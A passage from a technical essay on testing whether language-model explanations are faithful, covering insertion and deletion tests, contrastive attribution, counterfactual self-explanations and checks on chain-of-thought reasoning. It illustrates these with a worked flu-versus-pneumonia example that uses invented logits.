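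Chance and sensitivity to wording are serious problems, but both can be measured. If a company lets outsiders see only the model's answers, the tester has to estimate probabilities by running each note many times. With 100 runs of each version, a drop from 80 to 73 per cent has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. About 300 runs of each version would be needed to put that drop two standard errors from zero. The drop from 80 to 42 per cent would be clear with 100 runs of each.

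The objection that models ignore their input is less damaging. If a model answers flu whether or not the note mentions chills, the insertion test will show no effect, which correctly counts against an explanation that cites chills. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged answer can count as evidence against an explanation. Unnatural inputs are a harder problem, but adding "she also has chills" to a clinical note leaves an ordinary note, whereas deleting words may leave broken sentences. Additions lose this advantage if they contradict the rest of the note, for instance by reporting sputum in a patient with "a dry cough".

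### When the edit itself changes the answer

Editing an image can introduce a distortion much larger than the effect being tested. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the results. As they blacked out more patches, the network increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", apparently because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. It misclassified a photograph of a flatworm whether they removed the most important patches, the least important or a random selection. They call this distortion *missingness bias*.

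They then checked whether deletion separates good explanations from bad ones. They used LIME explanations of ResNet-50, of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, and of a network with another design, along with a set of random explanations. When they blacked out the regions that each set ranked highest, ResNet-50 changed its answer at roughly the same rate for all four. They also found that when they changed the colour LIME used to cover parts of the image, the resulting explanations agreed with one another little more than random ones do.

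A matched control would reveal this problem, because random patches would hurt the prediction as much as the important ones. But subtracting the control would not recover the true effect. If black squares alone have already changed the prediction from "flatworm" to "crossword puzzle", there is no "flatworm" prediction left for removing the flatworm's head to change. The subtraction in the insertion test likewise assumes that the effects of the edit and the feature add up, which is reasonable only when the controls have little effect.

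Jain and colleagues found two remedies. The first is to use a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes each as a token, so the tester can leave out a patch's token without painting over anything. The vision transformer in their experiments usually kept its answer, or gave a related one, even with large parts of the image missing. The second remedy, for other networks, is to train on images with half the patches missing. This reduced the bias, but the tester is then studying a retrained network. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) presents MCal, a correction that takes less computation because it only adjusts the outputs of the existing model. MCal needs the model's logits, and the paper leaves open how to correct language models whose owners don't reveal them.

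Text has a milder version of the same problem. Researchers often replace a removed word with a marker to preserve the grammar. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) uses the word "REDACTED" in brackets. A model may respond to the marker itself, which hints that something has been hidden.

### Inserting words and reading the new explanation

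In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues insert a word or short phrase into a model's input. When the insertion changes the model's answer, they check whether the explanation of the new answer mentions the inserted text. If it doesn't, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one case, a model judged how a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument relates to the sentence "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral", because the man might not be tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", which is sensible, since the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which did not mention the colour.

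Atanasova and colleagues trained a language model to propose insertions and compared it with a baseline that inserted random adjectives and adverbs. With each method, they tried four candidates in each of four positions. Combining the two methods, they found unfaithful explanations for up to 37 per cent of test inputs in e-SNLI, 52 per cent in a task about which of two sentences defies common sense, and 59 per cent in a set of common-sense questions. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only explanations of changed answers and depends on how well the search works.

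Depending on the model and the task, inserting random words changed the answer on 34 to 52 per cent of inputs, while the trained editor changed it on 47 to 60 per cent. These were small models from before the current generation, and allowing up to 16 attempts per input made a change by chance more likely. Still, if a random adjective can change the answer that often, a change after inserting "chills" is weak evidence about chills until the tester has given the controls the same number of attempts.

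Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word may act indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the input. An explanation that names that other part might then be more accurate. They expect this to be rare with insertions but did not test it.

The procedure adds a missing feature, but it doesn't test whether explanations that cite missing features are faithful. In the flu example, it would add chills and, if the answer changed to pneumonia, check whether the new explanation mentions them. It never checks the original explanation, "flu, because there are no chills". A model could therefore pass by citing chills whenever they are present, and still give false explanations that cite their absence.

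The tester can't apply the same rule to the original explanation either. Before the edit, the model answered "neutral" partly because the suit was not blue, but no explanation can list every absence, so omitting this one is not a fault. To test a reason that cites an absence, the tester has to start with the feature the explanation says is missing, insert it and check that the decision weakens. The explanation of the edited note is a second check. If the model now answers "pneumonia, because of the chills", the two explanations are consistent. If it answers pneumonia but cites only the fever, which was already in the original note, at least one of the explanations is wrong or incomplete.

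### Do models know what would change their answers?

When a model answers "flu, because there are no chills," it implicitly predicts that it would have been less likely to answer flu if chills had been present. Several studies have prompted models to make such predictions directly, by rewriting an input so that their own answer would change.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used tasks with few enough possible inputs to test them all. In one, the model judged from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, the researchers could collect the model's answer for all 1,920 combinations and know exactly which changes would reverse it. Two similar tasks concerned house prices and heart disease. The researchers then asked seven models to edit each input so that the answer would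 change, and gave the edited input to the same model in a fresh conversation.

When the instructions said nothing about the size of the change, the models nearly always succeeded, but they changed far more than they needed to. Asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available in 46 per cent of cases. On average, the models found the smallest sufficient change 2.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 per cent, and across all three tasks the models found the smallest sufficient change 14.9 per cent of the time.

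Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of the failures. Llama 3.3's answers were stable, with 91 per cent of its unsuccessful changes still failing under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models also identified the smallest of several changes with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy. But in 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the model never tried to predict its own answer, and it often treated the classifier as something other than itself. Instructing it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

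These results apply only partly to absence reasons, because every input already contained all the features and the models changed their values. Many failures were changes in the right direction that were too small, such as adding too few years to someone's age. Chills are either present or absent, so a model can hardly make that mistake with them, but it can claim that chills alone would have changed its answer when it would also have needed sputum. The opposite failure, changing more than necessary, applies more directly. "I would have said pneumonia if she had chills, sputum, chest pain and a cloudy X-ray" is probably true, but it tells the reader almost nothing about how much the chills mattered.

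#### Larger models and better prompts

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were much better at editing a text to reverse their own answer. It tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between one billion and more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and sentence pairs. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points. Going from one billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which adds more than 70 points, so the trend cannot continue much further before the share reaches 100%.

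Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Different tasks may explain the difference. A model can reverse a judgement about a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great", and making a larger edit than necessary doesn't lower its score. To find the exact age at which its judgement of someone's income changes, it has to know a fact about itself that general knowledge doesn't supply.

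Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but they changed the answer less often. The prompt made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. Similarly, a tester who asks a model to "list the symptoms whose absence matters" may get a list that a doctor would approve but that is less faithful to how the model decides.

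Training can make these explanations more faithful. Doi and colleagues identified the word in each text whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, then trained models to cite, redact or replace that word. On short social media posts, the share of a 13-billion-parameter model's one-word edits that changed its answer rose from 30 to 60 per cent. Training on one style of explanation also tended to improve the others. But two of the three styles can name only words already in the text, and in the third, which lets models add words, every training example replaced an existing word. A model trained this way gets no practice in citing what is missing, and might learn to cite the fever when the missing chills mattered more.

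### Predicting the model from its explanations

Even if models cannot locate exactly where their answers change, their explanations may help somebody else predict those answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions about health, business and ethics. For example, the two questions might describe patients who differ only in age and cholesterol. One model answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second question, with and without the explanation.

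The measure is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The gain is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove. If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. It varied more by subject, from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes.

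The explanations could also mislead. In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 13 to 15 per cent for the smallest models and between 6 and 9 per cent for most of the larger ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

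Most of the gain came from reasoning that another capable model could supply. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family). The drop was consistent, so a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about it that another model's don't. "No chills" might also help a predictor through general reasoning, because chills are a standard reason to prefer flu and most models respond to standard reasons.

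Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that insert random words, because the results may be irrelevant or incoherent. They also criticise tests that change one concept at a time, because models combine features in complicated ways. They took their pairs from real records that differed in at most two features. These pairs are realistic but isolate causes less well. If the second patient has both chills and a higher temperature, either could have changed the answer. Averages over thousands of records also cannot show whether a particular sentence about one patient is true. To check that, the tester still has to add chills to the note and compare the result with matched controls.

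None of these studies of self-explanation reports separate results for reasons that cite an absence. The 2026 data would allow that analysis, because many of the records state absences, such as "no exercise-induced angina" or "did not receive radiation therapy". In the breast cancer records, pairs that differed in radiation therapy were 1.83 times as likely to produce a highly misleading explanation as pairs that did not, the highest ratio for any feature in that set. But this figure combines pairs in which the second record adds the treatment with pairs in which it removes it, and explanations that mentioned the treatment with explanations that didn't. A researcher could select the pairs in which the first record states that a feature is absent and the second reports it as present, then compare how well the predictors did when the explanation cited the absence and when it didn't.

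## Does the cited reason favour the answer over the named alternative?

An insertion test that measures the probability of flu can support "flu, because there are no chills", but not "rather than pneumonia". Suppose a model chooses among three diagnoses. The table gives invented logits for a note that records a fever and "no chills", and for two edited versions of the note.

| Note | Flu | Pneumonia | Cold | Flu minus pneumonia | Probability of flu |
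|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, no chills | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 84% |
| No fever, no chills | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 26% |
| Fever, chills | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | −1 | 25% |

As in the earlier two-symptom model, both edits make flu much less probable, but only the chills edit changes flu's lead over pneumonia. Here the two edits lower flu's probability by about the same amount.

The fever does explain a different contrast, why the model answered flu rather than a cold. Without the fever, flu goes from 3 above a cold to 1 below. Removing the chills also narrows flu's lead over a cold, from 3 to 1.5, but doesn't reverse it.

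To test a contrastive reason, then, the tester can keep the insertion test and change what it measures. Let d(x) be the flu logit minus the pneumonia logit on note x, let X be the missing feature and let N be a matched control. Then

contrastive insertion effect = average of d(x + N) − d(x + X).

If flu's average lead in the controls is 1.8, the effect of chills is 1.8 − (−1) = 2.8. A tester who can see probabilities but not logits can calculate d, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of flu's probability to pneumonia's.

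### Heat maps for a contrast

A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, and an ordinary heat map mixes all the reasons for its choice, including grammar. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", and a heat map puts most of the weight on "from", which explains little more than the "-ing". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three attribution methods to explain why a model predicts one word rather than another. The resulting heat map highlights "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

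Let xᵢ be the embedding of token i (the vector that represents it in the input), and let x₋ᵢ be the input with that embedding set to zero. The gradient ∇ᵢd(x) describes how quickly d changes as each number in xᵢ changes. The three contrastive scores for token i are

gradient norm = ‖∇ᵢd(x)‖₁

gradient times input = ∇ᵢd(x) · xᵢ

erasure = d(x) − d(x₋ᵢ).

The gradient norm adds up absolute values, so it can't show which of the two answers a token favours. The other two scores are positive for tokens that favour the fact and negative for tokens that favour the foil. If erasing "fever" has the same effect as removing the fever in the table, the word's ordinary erasure score for flu is 4 − 0 = 4, and its contrastive score is (4 − 0) − (2 − (−2)) = 0.

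For erasure and for gradient times input, the contrastive score is the fact's ordinary score minus the foil's, but this isn't true of the gradient norm. If a token's gradient is (3, 1) for flu and (3, −1) for pneumonia, both L1 norms are 4, so subtracting them gives 0. The gradient of the difference is (0, 2), which has an L1 norm of 2.

Like other heat maps, all three give no score to chills that the note never mentions.

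Yin and Neubig first tested their methods on grammar, using GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. After "Many teenagers were helping", the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" right and "herself" wrong, so a good heat map should rank "teenagers" highly. The contrastive versions usually ranked the deciding word higher than the ordinary versions did. On one set of sentences about the gender of pronouns, the mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2 (1 if the deciding word always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) rose from 0.47 to 0.79 with gradient times input. But it fell from 0.98 to 0.60 on sentences where a word like "this" comes just before the noun it must agree with. Ordinary heat maps tend to highlight the last word before the prediction, which in those sentences is the deciding word. The grammar tests also measure plausibility more than faithfulness, because a heat map scores well if it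 highlights the word a grammarian would choose, whether or not GPT-2 relied on that word.

In a user study, ten graduate students in machine learning guessed which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. They were right 61.4 per cent of the time with no explanation, 63 to 64 per cent with ordinary heat maps and 65 to 66 per cent with contrastive ones. GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word in half of the examples. On those, no kind of heat map raised the students' accuracy above 52.3 per cent, close to chance.

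Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested whether contrastive heat maps are faithful. They hid the tokens that a heat map ranked highest and had a second model fill the gaps with text that suited the foil. If the heat map has found the tokens that matter, the answer should change after few replacements. For a small Gemma model trained to classify film reviews, changing the answer took replacing about 34 per cent of the tokens when the gradient norm ranked them, compared with 45 per cent for a random ranking. For a general-purpose version of the same model, the figures were 41 and 45 per cent. On news stories, the only task with more than two labels, no method consistently beat the random ranking for the general-purpose version. The study didn't test ordinary heat maps, so it doesn't show whether adding the contrast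 makes heat maps more faithful.

### Projecting onto the difference between two classes

The same subtraction works on hidden states. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, start from the last step of a classifier, which scores each class by the dot product of the final hidden state **h** with a vector for that class. The fact's score minus the foil's is then **u** · **h**, where **u** is the fact's vector minus the foil's. They project **h** onto **u**:

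C(**h**) = (**u** · **h** / **u** · **u**) **u**.

This keeps only the part of the hidden state that separates the two classes. The rest is at right angles to **u**, so it adds the same amount to both scores.

Suppose the vector for flu is (1, 1) and the vector for pneumonia is (1, −1), so **u** is (0, 2). A hidden state of (3, 1) gives flu 4 and pneumonia 2, as in the first row of the table. Removing the fever changes the state to (−1, 1), and reporting chills changes it to (3, −0.5), which reproduces the other two rows. Projecting the three states onto **u** gives (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, −0.5), which removes the effect of the fever but keeps the effect of the chills.

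Jacovi and colleagues measure a feature's effect by how much altering it changes the fact's share of the combined probability that the model gives to the fact and the foil. In the example, chills cut flu's share from 0.88 to 0.27, an effect of 0.61, while removing the fever doesn't change it. The projection can't alter this measure because it leaves **u** · **h** unchanged, so it adds nothing to the logit difference when researchers check one reason against one foil. The projection is useful for isolating the part of the hidden state that researchers should study further.

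They applied the measure to RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models often answer "follows" when the two sentences share many words. Removing information about shared words from the hidden state changed the balance between "follows" and "neither" by 0.433, but the balance between "follows" and "contradicts" by only 0.006. Like the fever in the example, shared words thus served as evidence for the answer over one alternative ("neither") but not over the other ("contradicts").

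These models also tend to treat negative words as signs of contradiction. Jacovi and colleagues rewrote sentences to include a negation without changing their meaning. On average, this favoured "contradicts" over "follows" by 0.195 and over "neither" by 0.051. This suggests that when a text states that something is absent, a word like "no" can move the margin by itself, regardless of the absence it reports.

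In a second experiment, the model had to identify people's occupations from short biographies. Removing information about gender had an effect of 0.804 on the choice between "paralegal" and "attorney", and 0.084 on the choice between "nurse" and "physician". In the data, 9 per cent of paralegals and 62 per cent of attorneys were men. If the model had explained "paralegal rather than attorney" by citing only the person's duties, the explanation would probably have left out an important factor, the person's gender.

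The method compares the model's answer with one alternative at a time, and it removes only information that a linear classifier can find in the last layer. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use a feature, because an earlier layer may already have used it.

### Contrastive reasons from people and from models

If people naturally explain by contrast, their reasons might resemble contrastive heat maps more than ordinary ones. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested this with 100 biographies of people in five medical occupations. They asked one group of annotators to highlight the words that showed why a person was, for example, a nurse, and another group to highlight those that showed why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. The second group highlighted four words on average, compared with eight for the first.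 In one surgeon's biography, only the first group highlighted "medical degree", which would suit a physician equally well.

Contrastive and ordinary heat maps agreed about equally well with both sets of human highlights. On these biographies, the two versions had correlations of about 0.9 for RoBERTa and 0.75 for GPT-2, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. On film reviews, which had only two labels, they were almost identical. In a two-label classifier, evidence for one label often counts as evidence against the other. If the two scores are exact opposites, subtracting one from the other doubles every value in the heat map without changing the pattern.

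Agreement with people again tests plausibility. But the similarity between the two versions also matters for faithfulness, because if an ordinary heat map and a contrastive one look the same, a tester can't tell from them whether the model's reason concerns flu in general or flu rather than pneumonia.

### Tracing mistakes on realistic tasks

Most of these experiments used short texts and a fixed list of answers. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied contrastive attribution to 926 failures by two small Qwen3 models in instruction following, tool use, mathematics and coding. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token, then an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1.

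They found usable pairs for 17 per cent of the failures with software tools, about 20 per cent of those in coding and in following instructions, and 41 per cent of those in mathematics. When they found no pair, it was usually because they lacked a suitable foil. In about two-thirds of the failures with tools and instructions, no single alternative token met their standard.

For the remaining failures, the researchers traced the logit difference back through the network by dividing it among the inputs to each layer. In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, and the smaller model wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The foil was "and". In a larger model, the word "commas" in the instruction counted strongly against writing one. It did not in the smaller model, which suggests that the smaller model wrote the comma because the instruction had too little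 influence.

In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, Tan and colleagues could find an explanation like this in the heat map alone. They could not explain many of the mathematical mistakes even after tracing the difference from layer to layer. In one, the model had to continue a calculation of 1.0175 to the twentieth power and wrote the digit 0 instead of 1. A heat map of the preceding text can't show how the network attempted the arithmetic.

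Reading the heat maps also required judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on the type of failure in only 39 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the task. After discussing their categories, they agreed on 83 per cent of the coding cases.

To check the heat maps, the researchers hid the highest-ranked tokens in 60 failures until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked every time and took 1.7 tokens on average. But the test counted any change away from the wrong token, including a change to another wrong one. It therefore supports the heat maps as explanations of why the model made the mistake, but only weakly as explanations of why it preferred the mistake to the correct token.

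In 12 cases they also tried other foils, and about 7.5 of the ten most important tokens stayed the same. They take this as a sign that their conclusions are stable. It could equally mean that the heat maps mostly explain the wrong token and depend little on the foil.

### Swapping the fact and the foil

When an explanation comes before the answer, a tester can edit the explanation. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) had one language model complete patterns such as "peanuts are … while raisins are …" and gave the result to a second model, which chose the answer. To test whether the second model relied on the contrast, they swapped the two alternatives, so that "peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet" would become "raisins are salty while peanuts are sweet".

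Without extra training, the swap lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points. On Winogrande, a set of two-choice puzzles about ambiguous words, one version fell from 59.2 to 56.2 per cent, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing (50 per cent). After training on similar puzzles, the same version fell from 79.1 to 75.3 per cent, losing about an eighth of its advantage, so the trained model seems to have depended less on the explanation. Even a model that depended entirely on the explanation would not have reversed every answer, because people judged that the swapped explanation favoured the other answer in only 67 per cent of the Winogrande cases they reviewed.

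Paranjape and colleagues also replaced the names of the alternatives with placeholders, so the second model couldn't see them. A trained model solved 63.2 per cent of these Winogrande puzzles without an explanation and 70.4 per cent with one, compared with 79.1 per cent when it could see the names. The explanations therefore contained useful information about the difference between the alternatives. But a model that uses an explanation when it has little other information may ignore it when the names are visible.

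Neither test works on a sentence the model writes after its diagnosis, because editing that sentence can't change an answer already given. A tester could put "flu, unlike pneumonia, fits a patient without chills" before the answer and swap the illnesses, but this would measure how the sentence affects the model's answer, not what produced the original diagnosis.

### Choosing the foil and comparing longer answers

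If the explanation names a foil, the tester should use it. If it doesn't, the tester can use the runner-up, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did. It is better to report each foil separately than to combine all the alternatives, which would bring back the original problem. In the first table, the odds of flu against the other two diagnoses together are 5.4 to 1 on the original note and about 0.35 to 1 after either edit, so the fever and the chills again look equally important.

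Answers of more than one token need a different comparison. "Viral bronchitis" and "viral pneumonia" share their first word, so the tester has to compare them at the first token where they differ, or add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer. Longer answers usually have lower totals, but this matters little because the tester compares the same two answers before and after the edit.

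Synonyms can also mislead the tester. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "flu" from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises that of "influenza" from 0.2 to 0.4. The logit for "flu" falls relative to the others, but the total probability of the diagnosis is still 0.8. The tester should add the probabilities of all wordings of each diagnosis before comparing the diagnoses.

For free-form answers, *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) replaces the logit with a score for the whole response. The method searches for a small change to the prompt that leads to a sufficiently different answer, such as one that a separate model judges to contradict the first. It requires only the tested model's responses, not its logits. To test the flu explanation, a tester could have the separate model judge whether the new answer diagnoses pneumonia instead. The separate model can make mistakes, so someone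 would have to check a sample of its judgements.

### Which score moved, and was the foil in contention?

A margin can change because the fact's score rose, the foil's score fell, or both. Suppose that with "chills" the model scores flu 4, pneumonia 5 and a cold 1, and that "no chills" lowers pneumonia to 2 and changes nothing else. Flu goes from 1 behind pneumonia to 2 ahead, just as in the first table. The missing chills again explain why the model answered flu rather than pneumonia, but here they only lowered pneumonia's score and were not a sign of flu in particular.

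Raw logits alone can't separate these cases, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the tester has to compare both answers with a third. In the first table, changing "chills" to "no chills" raises flu's lead over a cold from 1.5 to 3 and cuts pneumonia's lead over a cold from 2.5 to 1, so the evidence both favoured flu and counted against pneumonia. In the second case, flu's lead over a cold stays at 3 and only pneumonia falls relative to a cold. This comparison assumes that chills have no bearing on colds, so it is safer to repeat it with several other illnesses.

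The margin can also move when the foil has no chance of winning. Suppose measles has a logit of −8 on the original note, which makes its probability about five in a million. If adding chills lowers flu's logit from 4 to 2.5 and doesn't change that of measles, flu's lead over measles shrinks from 12 to 10.5. A test that uses only the margin would then pass the explanation "flu rather than measles, because there are no chills", even though the model was never close to answering measles, with or without chills.

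Eberle and colleagues found a related pattern in heat maps, where the contrastive explanation looked more like the ordinary one the more certain the model was of its answer. The tester should therefore report the foil's probability alongside the change in margin, and check whether any realistic edit would make the model choose the foil. Even if the foil's final probability is low, the model may have favoured it at an earlier stage and then dropped it.

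## Did the model weigh the alternative it says it rejected?

A model may explain a diagnosis by saying, "I considered pneumonia but rejected it, because there are no chills and no sputum." At its weakest, this means that pneumonia had a noticeable score at some point before the answer. It could also mean that the network represented pneumonia while working toward the answer or, more strongly, that reasoning about pneumonia changed the outcome. A weaker claim can be true when a stronger one is false. An illness might score well only because it is common, and a network might represent an illness without this affecting its answer.

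Where the sentence appears also matters. Many models now write out their reasoning, called *chain-of-thought*, before they answer. A sentence about pneumonia can affect the diagnosis if it appears in that reasoning, but not if the model writes it after the diagnosis.

### Scores before and during the reasoning

A tester can check whether pneumonia had a noticeable score by interrupting the reasoning at several points, asking for an immediate answer and recording the probability the model gives each illness. The table shows invented results for two models that write the same reasoning.

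| Where the tester asks for the answer | Model 1: flu | Model 1: pneumonia | Model 2: flu | Model 2: pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 44% | 50% | 93% | 2% |
| After "Fever and a cough fit flu or pneumonia" | 43% | 52% | 92% | 4% |
| After "but there are no chills and no sputum" | 86% | 9% | 95% | 1% |

In Model 1, pneumonia was ahead until the reasoning mentioned the missing symptoms. Model 2 favoured flu from the start, and nothing in its scores suggests that pneumonia was ever a serious candidate.

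Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the probability of each option before any reasoning, using three models of seven or eight billion parameters. They took the model's initial belief to be strong if most of the probability was on one option, and measured this with

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n,

where n is the number of options. H is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if all are equally likely. When flu, pneumonia and a cold have probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 per cent, as in an earlier example, H is about 0.48.

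When Mistral-7B started with a strong belief about a common-sense question, its reasoning tended to be shorter and to give fewer reasons to reject the other options. The reasoning also supported the initial answer more often. Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. Reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on these questions from 71.1 to 69.0 per cent, although it helped with algebra.

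These correlations are between averages over groups of questions, so they may look stronger than the pattern in individual answers. They also don't necessarily mean the reasoning is unfaithful. If a model is almost certain of flu before it starts, reasoning that says little about pneumonia is accurate on that point. Model 2 is more suspicious, because its reasoning describes competition between answers that doesn't appear in its scores.

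Researchers disagree about what it means when reasoning leaves the answer unchanged. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) find that models mostly give the same answer with and without reasoning, and they count this in the reasoning's favour. But a model that settled on an answer first and justified it afterwards would produce the same result. A stable answer counts against the claim that the written reasoning rejected pneumonia, unless the network had already rejected it before writing the first word.

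### Finding the alternative in the hidden states

Option scores can miss an alternative that the network represents but doesn't favour. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for such alternatives while the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers split the model's internal activity into features they could name, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

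Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that led to "habit" instead. The researchers also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and 70 per cent of the resulting lines ended with the injected word. In the carrot poem, these interventions worked only when applied at the line break. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

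These experiments show that "habit" was present and that the model could use it, but not that the model compared the two words and rejected "habit". To test that, the researchers would have to suppress "habit" and see whether this changed how strongly the model favoured "rabbit".

A medical case from the same research is closer to the clinical note. The prompt described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy). Features for pre-eclampsia were active, as were features for weaker candidates, including disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model chose reduced appetite instead, which fits those disorders. The quoted part of its explanation mentions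 only pre-eclampsia, so a model can also leave out an alternative that was present. The researchers describe this as a single, brief case study.

Other work gives clearer evidence that models represent alternatives than that they use them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which uses puzzles with two correct paths and a decoy, reports that the more accurate of two models also kept more information about its possible paths. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds planning in models with as few as one billion parameters, and shows that altering hidden states can change their rhymes and answers. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the hidden states at the line break in three families of models. But when they patched those states, they found that only Gemma 3-27B relied on them. The results of the two 2026 papers can both be right, because a model may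 respond to information that a researcher adds at a position without normally relying on what is stored there.

When there are only two options, a probe can identify the rejected one by detecting the chosen one. Sion (2026) found this problem in one experiment in *Before the Choice* and designed another to avoid it, using pairs of puzzles in which the model made the same choice but a different unchosen path led onwards. A method that relied only on what the two puzzles had in common would be right half the time. Sion's probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, which could easily be chance. Another probe might still have found the unchosen path, so Sion doesn't conclude that the model failed to represent it.

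In the clinical example, the tester can use several notes that all lead to flu but have different runners-up, such as pneumonia in one and measles in another. A probe that tells these notes apart can't be relying on the answer alone. The tester can then suppress the pneumonia representation and measure flu's lead over a third illness, such as a cold, rather than flu's probability, which rises automatically when pneumonia's score falls. If the model used pneumonia to interpret the missing symptoms, suppressing it should also reduce the effect of adding chills on that lead. If neither the lead nor the effect of chills changes, the model probably represented pneumonia without relying on it, provided the intervention removed the whole representation.

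### Removing the passage about pneumonia

The tester can check whether the written reasoning about pneumonia changed the outcome by deleting that passage and letting the model continue from there many times. One continuation isn't enough, because almost any cut could change the answer by chance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that models are often one token away from a very different answer. As a control, the tester can delete a passage of similar length that has nothing to do with pneumonia.

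Suppose the model answers flu in 90 of 100 continuations of the original reasoning, 88 after the control cut and 64 after the pneumonia cut. The 24-point difference between the cuts is about four standard errors, so the pneumonia passage probably affected the answer. If the model had still answered flu 87 times after the pneumonia cut, the passage would have made little or no difference.

The tester also has to read the continuations, because the model may write the deleted argument again. A small effect may then mean only that the model would have reached the argument anyway. Excluding the continuations that repeat the argument doesn't solve the problem, because the ones that never return to pneumonia may be those that already favoured flu.

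Altering the passage gives more specific evidence. The tester could change "there are no chills" to "nobody asked about chills" and leave the rest alone. If this lowers the model's probability of flu more than a matched change to another symptom does, the model was using the stated absence. Replacing the whole argument with "pneumonia fits better" is a weaker test, because a model may follow any conclusion placed in its reasoning, even if it would not have relied on the original one.

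*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared tests of this kind with the judgements of two experts who read more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models. In 5 of 16 combinations of model and question set, removing steps was worse than random guessing at identifying the reasoning that the experts considered unfaithful. Adding mistakes was worse than guessing in only 1. The paper found that adding mistakes worked well on algebra problems, where each step depends on the last, while edits to answers about facts often changed steps that didn't matter. But the experts had only the text to judge by, so they could have been wrong where they disagreed with a test.

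### Reasons written to fit the answer

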